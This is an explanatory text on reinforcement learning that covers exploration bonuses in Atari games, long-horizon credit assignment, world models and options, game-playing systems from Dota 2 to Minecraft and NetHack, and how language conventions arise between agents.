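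*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the noisy TV problem and its first remedy to 1991. The remedy was to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. The agent can't get better at predicting static, so it soon stops earning a reward for watching it. Burda and colleagues objected that measuring improvement takes too much computation to work at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new version of the idea, but still describes robust exploration around such distractions as an open problem. Random network distillation gives inconsistent bonuses, which *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to fix by replacing the fixed output with random samples.

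### Do the bonuses work in other games?

Montezuma's Revenge became the standard test for exploration, which made it easy to design methods that suited it. Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) compared several exploration bonuses under equal conditions in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. They added each bonus to Rainbow, tuned it on Montezuma's Revenge, and trained the resulting agent for 200 million frames per game.

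On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses clearly beat DQN's method of occasional random actions. The pseudo-counts from 2016 reached about 5,000 points and did as well as newer bonuses. But on five of six games known for difficult exploration, the bonuses did no better than occasional random actions, and all the methods stayed well below human scores. On easier games, the bonuses often lowered scores. Pseudo-counts did so in every easy game except Seaquest, while random network distillation only matched occasional random actions.

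Random network distillation had a tenth of its usual training in this comparison, and the team left out other techniques from the original paper, so the results don't show how well it would do with more training. A high score on Montezuma's Revenge is still poor evidence that a method explores well in general, as the comparison shows. The full version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), warns that progress may have been "obfuscated by good results on a single domain".

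### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet and colleagues blamed poor exploration on two problems. An agent may leave a promising area and forget how to get back. It may also fail on the way back, because it keeps trying random actions throughout the journey. Their method, Go-Explore, stores the situations it has reached and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a stored situation, with a preference for promising ones.
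2. Return to it by restoring the emulator's saved state.
3. Take 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction.
4. Store any new situation, along with the actions that led to it, or replace an old route with a better one.

To decide what counts as new, the program shrinks each screen to a coarse grey picture and treats screens with the same picture as one place. The stored routes are fixed sequences of actions, which fail when sticky actions disturb them, so the team used the routes as demonstrations to train a neural network under those conditions. The network averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge, about nine times the human average. In Pitfall, where earlier methods had scored nothing under the same conditions, it averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average of 6,463.

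Saved states make Go-Explore much easier, but they only partly explain its success. *Go-Explore* (2019), the team's first paper on the method, notes that classical tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves, scores zero in Montezuma's Revenge because the game has too many states. Go-Explore keeps the search manageable by grouping similar screens.

Go-Explore's score depends heavily on how situations are grouped. When the team grouped them by room, position, level and keys held, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million. Small hand-written programs extracted these facts from the screen. Another version, which averaged 97,728, used a trained policy to return to each stored place instead of restoring a saved state. It still used the hand-written programs, so the result doesn't show how well Go-Explore would work with neither those programs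 nor restored states.

Go-Explore also worked on a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found ways to reach all four shelves, and the policies trained on those solutions succeeded in 99% of trials. The experiment used saved states and hand-chosen features, such as whether the gripper was holding the object.

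### Agent57

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, wanted one set of settings that would work on every game, including games where a novelty bonus is a distraction. Agent57 uses two measures of novelty. One compares the current screen with earlier screens from the same episode, which discourages the agent from retracing its steps. It starts afresh with each new episode. The other, $\alpha$ (alpha), comes from random network distillation and fades slowly over the whole of training. The agent combines them as

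$$r^{\text{bonus}} = r^{\text{episode}} \times \min\{\max\{\alpha, 1\}, 5\}$$

so a screen that is new to the agent's whole history can earn up to five times the bonus of one that is new only in this episode.

Agent57 learns 32 policies, each with its own weight for the novelty bonus and its own discount factor. They range from policies that mainly seek novelty in the near term to policies that pursue the score over a long horizon. A controller picks one policy for each episode, favouring those that have scored well recently but sometimes trying others. This lets Agent57 explore heavily in one game and hardly at all in another, or change its approach as it learns.

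Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within five billion frames. It needed more than that to pass the baseline of 4,753 points on Montezuma's Revenge, one of the remaining six. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, which is about 41 years of continuous play and 390 times DQN's training. Skiing is hard mainly because the penalty for missing a gate arrives only at the end of the run. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57's tests were mostly deterministic, which made them easier than Go-Explore's tests with sticky actions.

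Agent57 needed many of its 78 billion frames because it learned inefficiently. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor, MEME, which scored about 41,000 points in Alien after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had only about 3,100 after a billion. If the title's 200-fold speed-up applied to Agent57's 78 billion frames, the total would fall to 390 million, or 75 days of play.

### What the remedies take for granted

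The Montezuma's Revenge scores in the table below come from different training budgets, so they are not directly comparable. They still show how much the results depend on outside help.

| Method | Score | Help beyond the screen and score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | None |
| Average human | 4,753 | Ordinary human knowledge |
| Pseudo-counts | 6,600 (one run) | A novelty bonus |
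| Random network distillation | 8,152 | A novelty bonus |
| Agent57 | Above 4,753 | Two novelty bonuses |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 | Saved states |
| Go-Explore with a return policy | 97,728 | Hand-written features |
| Go-Explore with both kinds of help | 1,731,645 | Saved states and hand-written features |

Novelty is a useful guide in Montezuma's Revenge because the game rewards players for getting into new rooms. Burda and colleagues trained some agents on the novelty bonus alone, without the score. In four of five runs with the best settings, the agent's best score was still 6,700, well above the human average. The agent needed keys to reach new rooms, and collecting them also earned points.

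Novelty and reward can also conflict. Badia and colleagues built a room with one coin and ended the episode as soon as the agent took it. An agent seeking the most novelty avoids the coin, because taking it would stop the agent from exploring the rest of the room. Burda and colleagues saw a milder conflict in Montezuma's Revenge. Once their agent had collected the points it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because such dangerous moments remained rare in its experience.

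The Atari games are also small enough that an agent can run out of new places to explore. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, and Pitfall has 255. Go-Explore found all of them when it had hand-written features. An agent that tries everything new in a world of this size has a reasonable chance of finding the rewards within its training budget.

### Exploration when nearly everything is new

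Most human tasks present far more new situations than a game with 24 rooms. A robot learning to cook by trial and error, for example, might earn a reward only when a diner orders the same dish again. Every spill of flour makes a pattern the robot has never seen, so a novelty bonus could keep it spilling flour indefinitely. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a similar weakness, in which an agent ignores a TV that flips between a few images but could watch one forever if it kept showing new images.

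Rewarding a robot for improving its predictions would help it ignore pure noise, but a kitchen also contains many things it could learn to predict and doesn't need to know. It might spend years studying how water drips from different taps. A human apprentice avoids this because she has eaten meals, can read a recipe and can ask another cook what matters.

If a diner really can give the reward, the obstacle is the amount of trial and error needed to earn it. Enough random cooking would eventually produce a good dish, just as enough random play eventually finds the first key. The Atari remedies reduced the trial and error by relying on the assumption that new places on the screen are likely to lead to rewards, but that assumption gives a robot in a kitchen very little guidance. Before the first reward, the robot cannot tell from the camera image or the unchanged score which new things are worth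 pursuing. Without outside information, the task is possible in principle, but the search is unlikely to become practical.

That information doesn't have to come from people. AdA, DeepMind's meta-learning agent, learned from simulated tasks which kinds of experiment tend to be useful in similar tasks. The puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 require a less familiar kind of exploration, because the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. A robot that had practised in thousands of simulated kitchens might also explore a real one sensibly, provided someone had built the simulations and included diners with realistic tastes.

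## Planning over long horizons

An agent that has found a reward still has to work out which of its earlier actions led to it, and this gets harder as the delay between action and reward grows. Much human work involves long delays. A farmer sows months before the harvest, and a builder who lays a bad foundation may not find out for years.

Researchers call such tasks long-horizon, but the term covers several difficulties that can occur separately:

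- A long episode has many steps between start and finish. A good Ms. Pac-Man player can keep one game going for a long time, but every pellet scores at once, so an agent can learn from a few seconds of play.
- A long delay separates an action from its consequence, as with the missed gates in Skiing that cost nothing until the run ends.
- A long chain of dependent subgoals has steps that are impossible until the player has finished the earlier ones. In the building game Minecraft, mining a diamond takes an iron pickaxe, making that takes smelted iron, and mining the iron ore takes a stone pickaxe.

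Atari-style learning has little trouble with long episodes alone, but dependent subgoals are harder because the agent must succeed at every step. An agent that completes each step 90% of the time will complete a 12-step chain 28% of the time. If it completes each step only half the time, it will finish the chain once in 4,096 attempts on average. Delayed rewards are also a problem, even when every step is easy.

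### What discounting does to a distant reward

With DQN's discount factor of 0.99 and about 15 decisions per second, a reward one minute away is 900 decisions away, so its present value is

$$0.99^{900} \approx 0.00012$$

of its full value. An agent that maximises this return should take one point now over 8,000 points a minute later. The table gives the same calculation for other discount factors, still at 15 decisions per second.

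| Discount factor | Time for a reward's value to halve | Value of a reward one minute away | Value of a reward one hour away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.6 seconds | 0.00012 | 2 × 10^−236 |
| 0.997 | 15 seconds | 0.07 | 3 × 10^−71 |
| 0.9997 | 2.6 minutes | 0.76 | 9 × 10^−8 |
| 0.99999 | 77 minutes | 0.99 | 0.58 |

Anyone can type a larger number into the program, so discounting is not a barrier in itself. The trouble is that a larger factor makes learning less stable. Q-learning builds each prediction on the next one, so errors add up along the way. If every training target is off by up to $\epsilon$ (here an error, not the rate of random actions), the prediction can be off by up to

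$$\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With a factor of 0.99, this is 100 times the original error. With 0.99999, it is 100,000 times.

### Credit assignment

Credit assignment means deciding which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with the game NetHack, where an action in one part of the dungeon can have unexpected consequences far away. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMem*, give the example of an agent that fails to write down a map coordinate at step 50 and gets lost around step 800. It is impossible to tell from the final score which step went wrong.

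DQN assigns credit by passing value backwards one decision at a time, so news of a consequence 900 decisions later has to travel through 900 predictions. An algorithm can avoid this chain by waiting until the end and crediting each action with everything that followed. But what followed also includes a great deal of luck. If each of the $n$ later decisions adds independent random variation with variance $\sigma^2$ (sigma squared), the return has variance

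$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = n\sigma^2$$

and estimating the average return to within a standard error of $\delta$ (delta) takes about $n\sigma^2/\delta^2$ episodes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that luck shifts the score by about one point per decision and the agent must estimate its average score to within half a point. If the consequence comes after one second, or 15 decisions, the agent needs 60 episodes, or a minute of play. After a minute's delay it needs 3,600 episodes, or 60 hours of play. After an hour's delay it needs 216,000 episodes, or nearly 25 years. Each time the delay grows 60-fold, the playing time grows 3,600-fold, because the agent needs 60 times as many episodes and each lasts 60 times as long.

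Discounting with a factor of 0.99 limits this variance to about 50 times that of a single decision, however long the game lasts. But it does so by giving little weight to everything distant, including the consequences the agent was supposed to learn about. Modern algorithms also reduce the variance in other ways, such as subtracting the expected return. In practice, the variance is therefore lower than in this example, but it still grows with delay.

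People can often identify the cause of a failure without gathering statistics over many attempts. A NetHack player who dies after eating a rotten corpse doesn't need thousands more games to know what killed her, because she already knows that spoiled food makes people ill.

### Looking ahead with a learned model

An agent with a world model can try out actions without playing them. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2019, learns three functions for this purpose:

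$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t) \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into an internal state $s^0$. The dynamics function $g$ takes a state and an imagined action and predicts the reward and the next state. The prediction function $f$ takes a state and outputs $p$, the probability of choosing each action, and $v$, the expected return from that state.

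Before each move, MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures. On each pass, it starts at the present state and follows actions that look promising or that it has rarely tried. When it reaches a state it hasn't examined yet, it uses $g$ to predict what happens and $f$ to estimate how good the result is. It then uses that estimate to update the values of the actions along the branch, so that actions leading to good states look better on the next pass. In Atari it makes 50 passes per move and then favours the action it explored most.

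MuZero's training compares its model's predictions with what happened in real play. The model has to predict the reward, the value and the chosen action, but it doesn't have to reproduce the screen image, so it can ignore scenery that doesn't affect the game. MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without using the rules in its search. It also set a new record across the Atari games, though it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge.

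MuZero's search does not look very far ahead in Atari games. Each pass adds one state to the tree, so 50 passes can reach at most 50 decisions into the future. That is most of a game in chess, but at 15 decisions per second, it is just over three seconds of an Atari game. Everything later depends on the value estimate $v$, which the network has to learn from experience.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, uses its model to train the policy that picks its actions, rather than to search before acting. The model learns to compress each observation into a state and to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. Starting from states reached in real play, DreamerV3 simulates sequences of 15 steps and adjusts its policy according to how well they turn out. A second network, the critic, estimates the return beyond the fifteenth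 step.

The imagined sequences are short because prediction errors accumulate. A model that predicts each step correctly 99% of the time will predict a whole 50-step sequence correctly about 60% of the time, and a 900-step sequence only about once in 8,000 attempts. World models help an agent learn more from its experience, but MuZero and DreamerV3 therefore still rely on passing value backwards from later states to earlier ones to account for distant consequences.

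### Options and hierarchies

People usually plan a journey in large steps, such as getting to the station, and work out the individual movements later. RL researchers call this temporal abstraction. The standard version is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh defined in 1999. An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. "Leave this room" might start anywhere in the room, use a policy for walking to the door, and stop in the corridor. A higher-level policy chooses among options instead of joystick movements.

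If option $\omega$ (omega) runs for $k$ steps, the Q-learning target becomes

$$y_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k \max_{\omega'} Q(s_{t+k}, \omega')$$

so one update carries value back over $k$ steps instead of one. Exploration also gets easier. Random play finds an exact sequence of 20 joystick actions about once in 10^25 attempts. If four options of five steps each lead to the same place, and there are 18 options to choose from, random choice succeeds about once in 105,000. An earlier study that Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, cite found that most of the benefit of hierarchy in RL comes from better exploration.

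All this assumes someone has supplied good options. In 2016, Tejas Kulkarni and colleagues gave a two-level version of DQN a list of objects on the screen as possible subgoals, and it learned to fetch the first key in Montezuma's Revenge. Getting an agent to find its own subgoals has been much harder.

One obstacle is that an agent can't tell which subgoals, such as doorways, lie on the way to a reward it has never reached. Methods that look for places common to many successful attempts don't solve this, because they need the successes first. Other methods ignore reward and look for skills that are easy to tell apart, but these can produce many distinct skills that don't help the agent reach the reward.

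Ordinary reward also gives an agent little reason to keep its options. The agent could use single actions to produce any behaviour it can produce with options, so the best option-based policy earns no more reward than the best flat one. In 2017, Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues trained options together with the policy that chooses among them, using only the reward. Researchers who used the method found that the options often degenerated, so that either one option ran for the whole game or every option stopped after a single step. The two levels can also disrupt each other's learning, because when the lower level changes an option, what the upper level has learned about it goes out of date. Cupiał and colleagues still describe learning such skills as an open problem.

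### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

The best evidence that Atari-style learning can manage long horizons without search or hierarchy comes from OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2. A match lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 decisions per player. OpenAI trained the system with PPO through self-play. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

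OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2018 that they, like most of their field, had expected long horizons to require something new, such as hierarchical RL. Their results suggested that scaling up existing algorithms mattered more than new ideas. Over ten months, OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, about 20,000 times as much as a professional with 20,000 hours of practice.

OpenAI also built a good deal of human knowledge into its Dota system. For each decision, the system received about 16,000 numbers describing the game, such as the health and position of each visible unit, instead of pixels. People wrote scripts that decided which items to buy, and they limited the choice of characters to 17 of more than 100. Most important for the long horizon, they rewarded agents for gold, kills and damaged towers throughout the match, so the agents got feedback well before the end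 of a 45-minute game. OpenAI also raised the discount factor to 0.9997 in early versions. At 7.5 decisions per second, this means a reward five minutes away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

DeepMind's AlphaStar is stronger evidence that a game-learning system can handle delayed rewards. It played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army over thousands of decisions. Its main reward was for winning or losing, with no discounting. By late 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the game's official European server. In the version DeepMind had shown that January, each agent had trained on up to 200 years of play.

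AlphaStar first learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded human games. During reinforcement learning, DeepMind kept its policy close to the imitation-trained policy and gave it extra reward for following human players' opening strategies. In DeepMind's comparisons, agents without the human data were far weaker. Learning from the recordings had therefore solved much of the long-horizon problem beforehand, and the win-or-lose signal at the end of each game was enough for an agent that could already play sensibly.

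Both systems show that RL can succeed at tasks with long delays. They did so in games that run faster than real time on thousands of machines and can be restarted freely. Luo and colleagues add that their observations, rewards and training were specific to one game, so their results don't show that the skill would transfer.

### NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that displays its world in text characters. The player has to descend more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon every time, and death is permanent. According to Cupiał and colleagues, a successful game takes tens to hundreds of thousands of turns. Human players typically take years to master it.

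In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition for programs that play NetHack. Hand-written bots clearly beat the neural agents, and the best bot's median score was nearly three times that of the best neural entry. No program came close to finishing the game. The winning bot, AutoAscend, was a collection of routines for exploring, fighting, eating and so on, with rules for switching between them, so its developers had in effect written the options by hand.

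Researchers now use NetHack mainly to test language models. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) made it one of six games in the benchmark they introduced in *BALROG*, and it has remained the hardest. The score, called progression, runs from 0% at the start of the game to 100% for winning. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* scores an agent on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level it reaches, and takes the better of the two. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRO-LONG* that a score in between is the share of human games reaching that point that went on to win, so it doesn't measure how much of the game the agent has completed.

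OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest average score in BALROG's first NetHack results, at 1.57%. In the leaderboard scores that Wu and colleagues reprinted in July 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was first at 6.8%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 2.0%. BALROG normally runs only five NetHack games per model, and Gemini 3 Pro's result has a standard error of 3.2 points, so one good game may account for much of its lead. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

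Better record-keeping raises these scores considerably. BALROG's standard agent sees only its last 16 observations. Fox and colleagues gave coding agents a complete log of the game, which the agents could search with programs they wrote. Their best single game reached 25.7%, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%. In another test, an agent played the same dungeon five times, keeping its log throughout, and its best game reached 40.8%. Both figures are best results rather than averages, and the second depends on being able to replay the dungeon. Wu and colleagues changed only how a smaller model managed its notes, and raised its average from 0.42% to 1.85%. One of their fixes was for a map file that had filled up with thousands of duplicate coordinates.

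#### Supplying the skills

Cupiał and colleagues tested directly how much ready-made options help. They wrote 78 skills in code, such as exploring, fighting at close range and leaving a shop. Each skill runs by itself until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as the character losing health. Fourteen language models then played NetHack without training on it, using single key commands, skills, or both.

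| Average over 14 models | Single commands | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Giving the models skills instead of single commands nearly tripled their progression in NetHack. GPT-5, the strongest of the models, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with skills and 3% with single commands. The models had the same knowledge of the game in both conditions, so much of their trouble with single commands came from having to carry out each plan one keystroke at a time.

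Skills also sped up learning. When the team trained two smaller models with PPO, those using skills gained 7.2 times as many dungeon levels as those using single commands. Part of this advantage comes from seeing more of the game. Both groups had the same number of training updates, but one skill can cover many game steps. This is a real benefit of skills, but it makes the comparison a less clean measure of learning from equal experience.

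No fixed set of skills covers everything in NetHack. In one game, GPT-5 was trapped in a vault where the guard demanded that it drop its gold, and no skill existed for that. Because it could also use single commands, it dropped the gold, walked out and went back to exploring with skills. Even so, an average progression of 2% is very far from winning. Ready-made skills make it somewhat easier to act over thousands of steps, but the model still has to decide whether to save a scarce item for a fight 20 levels down.

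### Minecraft

Minecraft has no score and no fixed ending, but its crafting rules create long chains of subgoals. Researchers long aimed for systems that could obtain a diamond, with defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, as a more distant goal. The help given to systems that reached these goals varied widely (see table).

| | VPT (2022) | DreamerV3 (2025) | Four Gemini 4 agents (2026) |
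|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Screen image | Small screen image, inventory and health | Text giving exact blocks, creatures and inventory |
| Actions | Keyboard and mouse | A short list, with one-step crafting and faster digging | Programs that call ready-made commands |
| Earlier human data | 70,000 hours of video | None | A large body of text and code, including material on Minecraft |
| Reward | For items on the way to a diamond pickaxe | For 12 milestones up to the diamond | None during the run |
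| Result | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes | Diamonds | Ender Dragon, in one run |

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI developed Video PreTraining (VPT). They paid people to play Minecraft, recorded their key presses and mouse movements, and used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer players' actions from video. They used this network to label 70,000 hours of online video, trained a second network to imitate the players, and then improved the second network with RL. When they applied the same RL to a network with random weights, it earned almost no reward. As in AlphaStar, imitation supplied long sequences of sensible behaviour that random exploration would almost never have produced.

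Shibu (2025), in *Google's AI Is Getting Really Good at Minecraft*, quotes the claim by DreamerV3's creators that it was the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch "without human data or curricula". A new world replaced the old one every 30 minutes, so the agent could not memorise a route. Shibu describes nine days of continuous play, which matches the computing time, but the 100 million training steps come to about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed.

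DreamerV3's world reset after 30 minutes, so any diamond it found had to come within that time. The press reported that it found diamonds as fast as a skilled human, in under 30 minutes, but how often it succeeds would be a better comparison.

ZME Science's *Google's AI Mastered Minecraft Without Being Taught* mentions that DreamerV3 received small rewards when it made progress. These mattered a great deal because the agent imagined only 15 steps at a time, less than a second of Minecraft. With its discount factor of 0.997 and 20 steps per second, a diamond ten minutes away would count for about 2 × 10^−16 of its value. The agent could learn the sequence of steps leading to a diamond because it received a reward for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the iron pickaxe and the diamond itself. People who knew Minecraft had picked those milestones. DreamerV3 learned to reach each one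 from images and trial and error, which is impressive, but it did not have to discover what the subgoals were.

#### The Ender Dragon

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reported a much longer chain. Four copies of a general-purpose coding agent from Google DeepMind started in a random world with one instruction, to defeat the Ender Dragon. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

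The agents wrote short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library with commands for walking to a place, digging a block or crafting an item, and read the text that came back, without ever seeing the screen. Each agent wrote about 700 programs in 27 hours, while a keyboard-and-mouse player at 20 steps per second would make nearly two million decisions in that time. The programs work much like options, which Singh and two others defined in 1999. Unlike the NetHack models, these agents wrote their own options. They also kept the useful parts, such as a routine for staying afloat, and shared their notes.

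Some of the planning was good. To find the underground stronghold with the dragon's portal, one agent threw two of the game's guiding eyes from different places, recorded their flight and calculated where the lines crossed. The calculated point was 43 metres from the portal room and 1.3 kilometres from the agents' village. When another agent drowned carrying all twelve eyes they needed, a teammate recovered them two and a half minutes before they would have vanished.

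The dragon fight went badly. It took nearly 14 of the 27 hours, and the dragon killed the agents 69 times. The agents were about 21 hours into the run before one of them pointed out that crystals on top of the surrounding pillars kept healing the dragon. Minecraft guides explain this, and Gemini 4 had learned a great deal about the game from its training data. Evidently, even this system can know a fact and still fail to use it at the right point in a long task.

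Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had help. Mineflayer revealed blocks hidden behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, a plugin found paths around obstacles, and the game ran on Easy difficulty. The result comes from a single run, the first they tried, so the agents' success rate is unknown. Two hobby projects had also reported killing the dragon shortly before. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 high-level tools on Normal difficulty, and the other used a known world in Peaceful mode.

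The run shows little about Atari-style learning, because the agents didn't learn from pixels and a score, and their weights did not change. It does count against the view that no current machine can complete a chain of steps this long. As Luo and colleagues note, a planner with a semantic interface gets different support than a policy that has to use the keyboard and mouse, and no system has yet killed the dragon with keyboard and mouse starting from a new game.

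### Projects nobody can replay

In games, long horizons limit learning mostly because they require prohibitive amounts of play and computation. Dota 2 has long matches and delayed consequences, and OpenAI overcame both with 45,000 years of play and a carefully designed reward. As algorithms or hardware improve, more such games become learnable.

A human project such as building a bridge differs from a game because nobody can restart it. If a bridge takes three years to build, the 60 attempts needed in even the easiest case of the credit-assignment example would take 180 years in sequence. A large firm could build 60 bridges at once, but no two would have the same river, budget or soil, and the firm would have to let the early ones collapse. Atari-style learning assumes a simulator and restarts. When a project offers neither, their absence is the more basic problem, because it makes the required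 number of attempts impossible.

With an accurate simulator, some long tasks would become ordinary RL problems, though they would need a lot of computation. Planning the movement of containers through a port might be one, since a computer can simulate a few months of port traffic in minutes. A learned world model could replace the simulator, but MuZero and DreamerV3 learned theirs from millions of steps in games they could restart. A project that happens only once can't provide that kind of experience.

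People manage such projects without replaying them. They draw on their own and other people's earlier projects, and they check the work at intermediate stages instead of waiting for the final result. The Gemini agents did something similar, and apart from six server restarts they played their world straight through. But mistakes in that world were easy to recover from, because a player who died came back at its bed and could try again with the bridge still standing.

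## Language and other human conventions

People can learn from projects they took no part in by hearing or reading about them. An engineer, for example, can read about why a bridge collapsed. There are two reasons to doubt that a machine could learn the language needed for this from reward alone. First, there are so many possible sentences that trial and error may never find a useful one. Second, people settled the meanings of words among themselves, so an agent that never encounters their language cannot work those meanings out.

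### The number of possible sentences

An agent with 18 joystick actions can form 18^10, or about 4 × 10^12, different sequences of ten moves. An agent with a vocabulary of 10,000 words can form 10^40 sequences of ten words. If it picks words at random, nearly everything it produces is gibberish.

A win-or-lose reward does little to narrow the search. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent wins with probability $p$, finding out whether it won gives it an average of

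$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is at most one bit per episode, when the agent wins half the time. An agent that babbles and wins once in a million attempts gets about 0.00002 bits per attempt. By contrast, a network that learns to predict the next word of a written text finds out the right answer at every word, which can be worth up to $\log_2 10{,}000$, or about 13 bits. Real text is easier to predict than that, so the average is lower, but the network doesn't have to succeed at anything before it starts learning.

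Counting possible sentences makes the task look harder than it has to be. A network can choose one word at a time, so it needs 10,000 outputs instead of the 10^40 that DQN's design would require. Many sentences also serve the same purpose, and an agent that has learned "red" and "ball" may not have to learn "red ball" separately. The argument is therefore about efficiency, and better algorithms could weaken it.

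Text adventures show on a small scale how many possible actions language creates. The game describes a scene in words, and the player types commands such as "open the mailbox". Jericho, a toolkit that Matthew Hausknecht and colleagues released in 2020, turns these games into standard RL tasks, as ALE did for Atari. One of the games, Zork I, recognises 697 words, which gives about 240 billion possible four-word commands. Jericho reduces this to about 115 million by supplying 237 sentence patterns with up to two blanks each.

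There were too many possible commands for the best learning agent in the Jericho study, so it chose from a list of those that would have some effect in the current situation. Even with this help, it scored only about 33 of 350 points in Zork I. It had to discover by experiment that a lantern is useful in the dark, which human players know before they start.

Researchers now use the same games to test large language models, whose training text already includes words such as "lantern". *TextQuests* (2025) uses Jericho to run 25 of the games, including all three parts of Zork. A high score would be evidence of what a model can do with its knowledge of English, but not that it could have learned English from reward.

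### The lever game

A convention, in the philosopher David Lewis's sense, is a regularity that solves a coordination problem and that people keep following because others do, although a different one would have worked as well. Driving on the left, for example, is the right choice where everyone else does it, but studying cars and roads alone would not reveal which side a country drives on.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show what this means for self-play. Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get a reward, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other. If they choose different levers, they get nothing.

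Suppose two agents train together, starting with random choices. They happen to match on the sixth lever, both get a reward of 1, and both become more likely to choose it again. Soon they choose it every time and earn the highest possible reward. Another pair, training separately, may settle on the second lever in the same way. If an agent from the first pair then plays with one from the second, they will probably fail to match. Across many of these mixed pairs, partners match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11.

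Two strangers who reasoned about the problem would both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that differs from the rest. Agents trained by self-play learn to avoid that lever, because a pair that has agreed on a lever gets a higher reward from any of the others. Longer training only reinforces each agent's arbitrary choice.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, trains an agent with a partner whose view of the game has been randomly relabelled. The agent's sixth lever might be its partner's third. Relabelling can swap only levers with the same payoff, so the 0.9 lever keeps its identity. If both agents choose that lever with probability $q$, their expected reward is

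$$0.9\,q^2 + \frac{(1-q)^2}{9}$$

because two agents who both choose a 1-point lever match only one time in nine. The expression is 0.11 when $q$ is 0 and 0.9 when $q$ is 1, its highest value. In the experiment, agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever with their training partners and with strangers.

Other-play works here because one lever in the game stands out, but no pairing of words with meanings stands out in the same way. Suppose two agents need names for 20 objects and have 20 meaningless sounds. They can pair sounds with objects in 20!, or about 2 × 10^18, ways, and every pairing works equally well. If a second community picks its own pairing at random, the two communities will agree on one word on average, and that average would be the same with 10,000 words. An agent therefore cannot learn which pairing people use by playing with copies of itself, however long it plays.

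The missing information is not very large. Identifying the correct pairing of 20 names takes $\log_2 20!$, or about 61 bits, and 10,000 names take about 118,000 bits. A learner that always asked the most informative yes-or-no question, one every ten seconds, could in principle learn the larger list in about 330 hours. A real language contains far more than a list of names, but the calculation shows that the amount of information is less of an obstacle than its source, which has to be someone who speaks the language or something a speaker made.

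### The codes that agents invent

In 2016 and 2017, several research groups reported that agents rewarded only for success at a shared task that required communication had invented codes that people could interpret, often with separate symbols for separate ideas. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examined how much of this depended on the set-up.

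In their game, one agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, making 64 possible objects. Another agent has to find out two of these properties. It sends a symbol and receives one in reply, then guesses after two such exchanges. The symbols have no meaning at the start. Both agents gain a point if the guess is right and lose ten if it is wrong. The team trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

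| Symbols for questions | Symbols for answers | Can the answering agent remember the first round? | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

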